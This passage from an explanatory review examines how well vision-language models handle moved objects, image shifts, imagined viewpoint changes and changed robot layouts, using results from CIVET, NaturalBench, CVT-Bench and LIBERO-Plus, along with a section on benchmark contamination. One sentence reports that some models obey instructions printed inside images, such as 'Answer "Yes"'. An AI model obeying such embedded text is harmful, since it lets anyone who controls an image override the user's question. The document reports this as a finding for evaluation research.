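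On sheen questions, LLaVA-NeXT 13B scored from 45% towards the corners to 81% near the centre. That range by itself is weak evidence of a position effect, because only 48 of the objects are matte or glossy. With so few questions per cell, chance alone would spread 81 cells about that widely around an average of 64%. The clustering of high scores near the centre is better evidence.

Position mattered much less for the two stronger models, Molmo and Qwen2-VL. Molmo's accuracy on shape was almost perfect everywhere except the upper right corner. Both models made few colour errors, and these were scattered across cells, as a constant error rate of 1% or 2% would produce. However, Molmo again did worst in the upper right, and Qwen2-VL had more low-accuracy cells in the bottom row. Rizzoli and colleagues conclude that performance "heavily depends" on position, which describes LLaVA-NeXT better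 than Molmo or Qwen2-VL.

*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) is the later version of the study in which Zhu and colleagues moved a matching picture around a 3 × 3 grid. It found a similar order among the models, with LLaVA-v1.6 (another name for LLaVA-NeXT) varying most with position and Qwen2.5-VL least. The newer Qwen3-VL varied more than Qwen2.5-VL, so a later release isn't always steadier.

### Why a complete sweep helps

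Rizzoli and colleagues tested a single object in all 81 positions on CIVET's grid, so they could not miss a position where a model fails, whereas five thousand random tries on a CLEVR item can easily miss a rare failure. They also turned off random sampling in the models' word choice, so a second run would give the same answers.

The same data could be used to calculate worst-case robustness on the grid exactly, as the share of objects that a model names correctly in all 81 cells. The published averages can't replace this figure, which could be much lower. If errors were independent, a model with 99% average accuracy would name only 44% of objects correctly in all 81 cells.

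Testing every arrangement takes far more computation with each added object. Two objects have 81 × 80 = 6,480 arrangements, and Rizzoli and colleagues tested them all. Three have 511,920, so they returned to sampling and tested 4,374 scenes. The central study faced the same limit on its smaller grid.

One advantage of CIVET's flat scenes over CLEVR's is that an object keeps its size wherever it is placed. In CLEVR's perspective view, an object that moves back also looks smaller, and size strongly affects how these models perform. When Rizzoli and colleagues repeated the test with cut-out photographs of zebras, giraffes and elephants, shrinking the animals to a quarter of their area lowered LLaVA-NeXT 7B's score by 50 percentage points at one image resolution. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) applies the same control to CLIP-family models, placing an object of fixed size in either the central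 cell or the outer ring.

### Relations between objects

Rizzoli and colleagues also tested relations between yellow objects of different shapes. In one question, the model had to say where the star was relative to the triangle, choosing from four diagonal options, such as "above left", and four for objects in the same row or column, such as "directly left". Other questions were about which object was nearest to a third, or whether one object was smaller than, larger than or the same size as another.

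| Accuracy (%) | Guessing | CLIP | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Molmo-O 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 13 | 20 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 46 |
| Nearest object | 50 | 51 | 54 | 59 | 76 | 83 |
| Relative size | 33 | 49 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 54 |

In the test in the first row, there are 1,296 ways to place the star above and to the left of the triangle, all with the same correct answer. Each diagonal relation therefore has a complete set of answer-preserving rearrangements. Qwen2-VL was right on less than half of all arrangements, so it must have failed on many arrangements in at least some of these sets.

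The wording may explain some of the errors. If the star is one row above the triangle and eight columns to its left, the correct answer under the scoring rule is "above left", but many people would call that "directly left". The "directly" options were the hardest for the models, but they are the correct answer in only 20% of the arrangements, so they can't account for most of Qwen2-VL's errors.

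Poor recognition doesn't fully explain the failures either. Both LLaVA-NeXT models recognised triangles almost perfectly when a triangle was alone in the image, but according to Rizzoli and colleagues, they mostly failed when a question required them to use a triangle to find the object closest to it.

Some later models do far better on simple layouts. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models by swapping the positions of two objects, which should reverse the answer. On synthetic scenes of two or three objects, five of the ten had perfect accuracy and perfect consistency across the paired images. The task is easier than CIVET's because each question concerns only one axis, such as left and right, but CIVET's low scores on relations are still best read as a result about 2024 models.

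### The comparison with people

CIVET's abstract states that the models fall short of human accuracy. The evidence is a single question, "Where is the yellow star?", asked about one object in 81 positions. Mechanical Turk workers gave eight answers per image and scored 73%. The best models scored 61% and 62% on the same kind of question across all 72 objects.

People's errors here come mostly from a different use of the word "centre". Rizzoli and colleagues divided the grid into nine equal blocks, so "centre" covers three columns. Most people used "centre" for the middle column only and called the columns on either side "left" and "right". This conflicts with the answer key in two of the nine columns, or 22% of the cells, which accounts for most of the 27% marked wrong. On the vertical division, people agreed with the key almost perfectly.

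The comparison therefore measures how closely people and models share an arbitrary convention. It doesn't test whether people recognise a star equally well in every cell, though they very probably do.

### Shifting the whole image

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, kept the objects' relative positions and altered the image as a whole. They made 27 versions of each photograph. In eight, they shifted the image sideways by 4 to 16 pixels and moved the strip pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. In eight more, they added or removed a border of up to 16 pixels. In the rest, they shrank the image by a tenth, rotated it by 30 degrees or printed a short text across it.

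The main test set was NaturalBench, in which each question comes with two photographs that have different answers, so a model that ignores the images can't get both right. The table gives the percentage of items on which a model's answer changed at least once. The two closed models, GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered only the first 560 items.

| Model | Shift | Border | Shrinking | Rotation | Printed text | Any change |
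|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 17 | 8 | 17 | 25 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24 | 21 | 9 | 30 | 28 | 52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 14 | 13 | 2 | 27 | 13 | 36 |
| InternVL | 14 | 14 | 2 | 21 | 12 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 18 | 8 | 15 | 92 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 | 17 | 6 | 16 | 41 | 49 |

GPT-4o's figure for position is 19%. Its 93% figure is easy to misquote because nearly all of it comes from printed texts such as 'Answer "Yes"', which some models treat as instructions.

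A single shift changed far fewer answers, from 4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 8% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. If GPT-4o's changes were independent, eight shifts with an 8% chance each would affect about 49% of items. The actual figure was 19%, so the changes cluster on certain items, and the answer to an affected item changes on about three or four of the eight shifts.

The unstable items seem to be ones on which the model is unsure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 78.7% of the original items. Its answers stayed the same under visual changes on 71% of items, and it was right on 88% of those. This implies that it was right on only about 56% of the unstable items, where guessing between two options would score 50%. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show exceptions. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a photograph contained two monarch butterflies, a two-pixel shift changed its answer from "yes" to "no",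 and the probability of the answer changed greatly instead of staying near one half.

Rewording had a similar effect. A language model wrote ten new versions of each question, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer at least once on about 33% of items. It did so on 39% when the question was translated into eleven other languages. Some rewordings may have altered the meaning slightly, so these figures are probably a little too high.

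LLaVA-1.5-7B was the steadiest model in the table and also one of the oldest. It reduces every image to 336 × 336 pixels, so a shift of four pixels in a large photograph may almost disappear before the model processes it. A weaker model may also be steady because it uses less information from the image.

One likely cause of the changed answers is that a shift of even a few pixels changes which part of an object falls into each of the vision encoder's patches. These shifts keep the objects in the same order, so they can't show that a model misunderstands spatial relations.

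A rearrangement test has to allow for this effect, because moving an object also shifts its pixels. If moving one object changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers, that would be no more than a harmless shift of the whole photograph changes. The natural control is to shift the whole image by the same distance and subtract the changes this causes. The correction would matter most for counting questions. On SeedBench, another test set, shifts changed at least one answer for 31% of them, compared with 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. Counting questions were also among the most vulnerable in the CLEVR game.

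### Imagined changes of viewpoint

In *CVT-Bench*, Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) keep the objects still and move the viewer. The benchmark has 100 new scenes from CLEVR's generator, with 5,703 questions, and 100 real rooms. A model receives one picture and must work out, without seeing the new view, how two objects would be positioned relative to each other if the camera circled the scene by a multiple of 45 degrees or looked down from above.

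In the four-object scene used earlier, the green cylinder is at (−2.5, −1.5) relative to the red cube, so it is to the left and in front of the cube. After half a turn, (x, y) becomes (−x, −y), and the cylinder is to the right and behind. A quarter turn in one direction takes (x, y) to (y, −x), so the cylinder moves to (−1.5, 2.5), to the left and behind. Unlike an answer-preserving rearrangement, this test requires the model to change its answer according to an exact rule.

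Vellamcheti and colleagues score answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's stated relations that are correct with the share of all correct relations that it states. They also check whether all of a model's answers about a scene could be true together. For example, no arrangement fits if a model places A left of B, B left of C and C left of A. The table gives results for the CLEVR scenes shown as pictures, first with one scene per prompt and then with 20 (10 for GPT-5.2, which couldn't complete its replies for 20).

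| Model | F1, one scene (%) | F1, many scenes (%) | Scenes with compatible answers, one scene (%) | Scenes with compatible answers, many scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2 | 68.2 | 97 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 63 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.0 | 45.9 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 OS | 71.8 | 53.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 73.3 | 54.3 | 7 | 0 |

Compatibility is a severe test, since one contradiction among some 57 answers is enough to fail a scene. When the researchers took the correct answers and reversed just 1% of the relations at random, only 36% of scenes still passed. A score of 8% therefore doesn't mean that Kimi K2.5 answers at random. Gemini's 97% is the more striking figure. Its answers contained errors, but in nearly every scene they described an arrangement that could exist, as one would expect from a system that reasons soundly about a slightly misread picture.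 (An answer that leaves out a relation can't contradict anything, so some of Gemini's errors may simply be omissions.)

### Misread pictures or faulty turns

Vellamcheti and colleagues replaced the picture with a list of the objects and their bounding boxes. Average F1 for single CLEVR scenes rose from 78% to 85%, so some of the errors came from misreading the picture. When the list also included the correct relations for the original view, the average was 83%, even though the models then mainly had to apply the turn.

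A second check treated each model's answer for the original view as correct, even if it was wrong, and used it to work out what the model should answer after each turn. The models gave the expected answer on 94% of half turns but only 64% of quarter turns. Since this check doesn't count a consistent misreading of the scene as an error, the failures on quarter turns come from the turning itself.

For a half turn, the model only has to replace each word with its opposite. A quarter turn swaps the two axes, so "in front" may become "left". When models gave a wrong pair of relations for a quarter turn, 74% to 82% of those answers matched the simpler relation for no turn or a half turn. An equally wrong alternative accounted for only 4% to 8%. The models seem to use an easier rule, as a CLEVR model does when it uses the half-picture rule.

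People don't find the task easy either. Three annotators answered about 180 questions on three of the CLEVR scenes and reached an F1 of 85%, while the models averaged 80% on the same questions. Gemini's 94% covers all 100 scenes, so it isn't strictly comparable with the annotators' score, but these results don't suggest that Gemini does worse than people when it sees one scene at a time.

### What the matched controls show

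Scores fell sharply when one prompt contained many scenes. A prompt with 20 scenes has more than 1,100 questions, so the length of the task could be the cause. To test this, the researchers kept one scene at the same place in the prompt and changed what surrounded it. In one control, they removed the pictures of the other 19 scenes and replaced the accompanying text with an irrelevant sentence, repeated to the same length. In the other, they kept the 19 pictures but limited the questions about them to simple attributes.

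Both controls used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 OS, with 15 scenes for the picture version. The irrelevant text raised Gemini's F1 from 69.5% to 88.3%. It also raised a measure of how well correct relations persist across questions from 0.29 to 0.66, where 0 means independent answers and 1 is the best possible result. Long text is therefore not the main problem. With the attribute questions, the spatial scores recovered only partly, although the models answered at least 93% of the attribute questions correctly.

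Qwen's recovery with attribute questions was large enough to rule out chance, which suggests that questions about other viewpoints interfere with one another. Gemini's recovery was not, so the presence of 19 other pictures may be enough to cause its errors. Under either explanation, the models fail to keep scenes apart, which the CLEVR game can't detect because it presents one scene at a time.

### Moved objects in robot tasks

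Mouselinos and colleagues also worry about robots, because a robot that makes a mistake about a moved object will fail at its action. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten robot-control models in simulation. These models produce movements from camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the black bowl next to the cookie box". In the layout test, the researchers either added unfamiliar objects to the scene or changed the target's position and orientation. They kept the relations that the instruction depends on, so the bowl stayed next to the cookie box.

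| Model | Success in the original layout (%) | Success in changed layouts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task sets together | 97.6 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 76.5 |

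The average loss is about 30 percentage points, far more than any CLEVR model lost under random rearrangement. The table combines both kinds of change, but Fei and colleagues also tested them separately. Extra objects made little difference to five of the models (π0, π0-fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA), but moving the target caused a large drop. Fei and colleagues conclude that these models have memorised where the target usually is.

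Moving a bowl changes the movement a robot must make, even though the instruction stays the same, so the rearrangement is not answer-preserving. A model that repeats the movement it has learned will fail. A new orientation can also make an object harder to grasp, so some of the failures may come from difficulty grasping the bowl rather than from errors in locating it.

### The missing adversarial test

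No one appears to have published an adversarial rearrangement test of a current vision-language model. The CLEVR adversary could in principle work against a closed system, but each of its many attempts would require a rendered scene and a paid query.

The result would also need a control for ordinary instability, since shifts of a few pixels affect nearly a fifth of GPT-4o's answers within eight tries. A fair test would include shifts of the whole image as well as random rearrangements, with the same number of tries for each. Only the failures that the adversary found beyond those produced by both controls would point to a weakness specific to the arrangement of objects.

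### CLEVR-like images in training data

Rizzoli and colleagues drew new images partly because CLEVR scenes may have been in the models' training data. CLEVR has been public since 2016, and developers often don't disclose what their models trained on. Rizzoli and colleagues don't name any model known to have trained on CLEVR. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images from every benchmark it analysed in the large collections that developers use for training. This makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't confirm it for CLEVR.

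*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out that questions built from templates can leak, as well as copies of images, because a model can learn the pattern of the wording. CLEVR has so few question templates that even a modest sample would cover most of them. A model trained on them would no longer be a general model taking an unfamiliar test. The Qwen3-VL-8B that Lu and colleagues trained on edited CLEVR scenes is a known example.

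A model that has memorised a picture could answer the original question from memory but have to work out the answer after rearrangement, so its accuracy could fall even if it reasons at least as well as other models. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) uses this drop to detect models that have trained on test items. The study deliberately trained open models on such items and then changed the items' meaning. It reports that the method consistently identified the contaminated models, where earlier methods had failed or given mixed results.

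A model can also appear robust to answer-preserving rearrangements because it recalls the CLEVR answer from the question and the set of objects, regardless of their positions. Only a move that changes the answer would reveal this.

New images remove only some of these advantages. CVT-Bench renders new scenes and asks about viewpoints that CLEVR's questions never mention, so memorised answers would not help, but a model trained on CLEVR would still recognise the objects easily. CIVET avoids CLEVR's look altogether by using flat shapes, but its materials are public, so later models may have trained on them.
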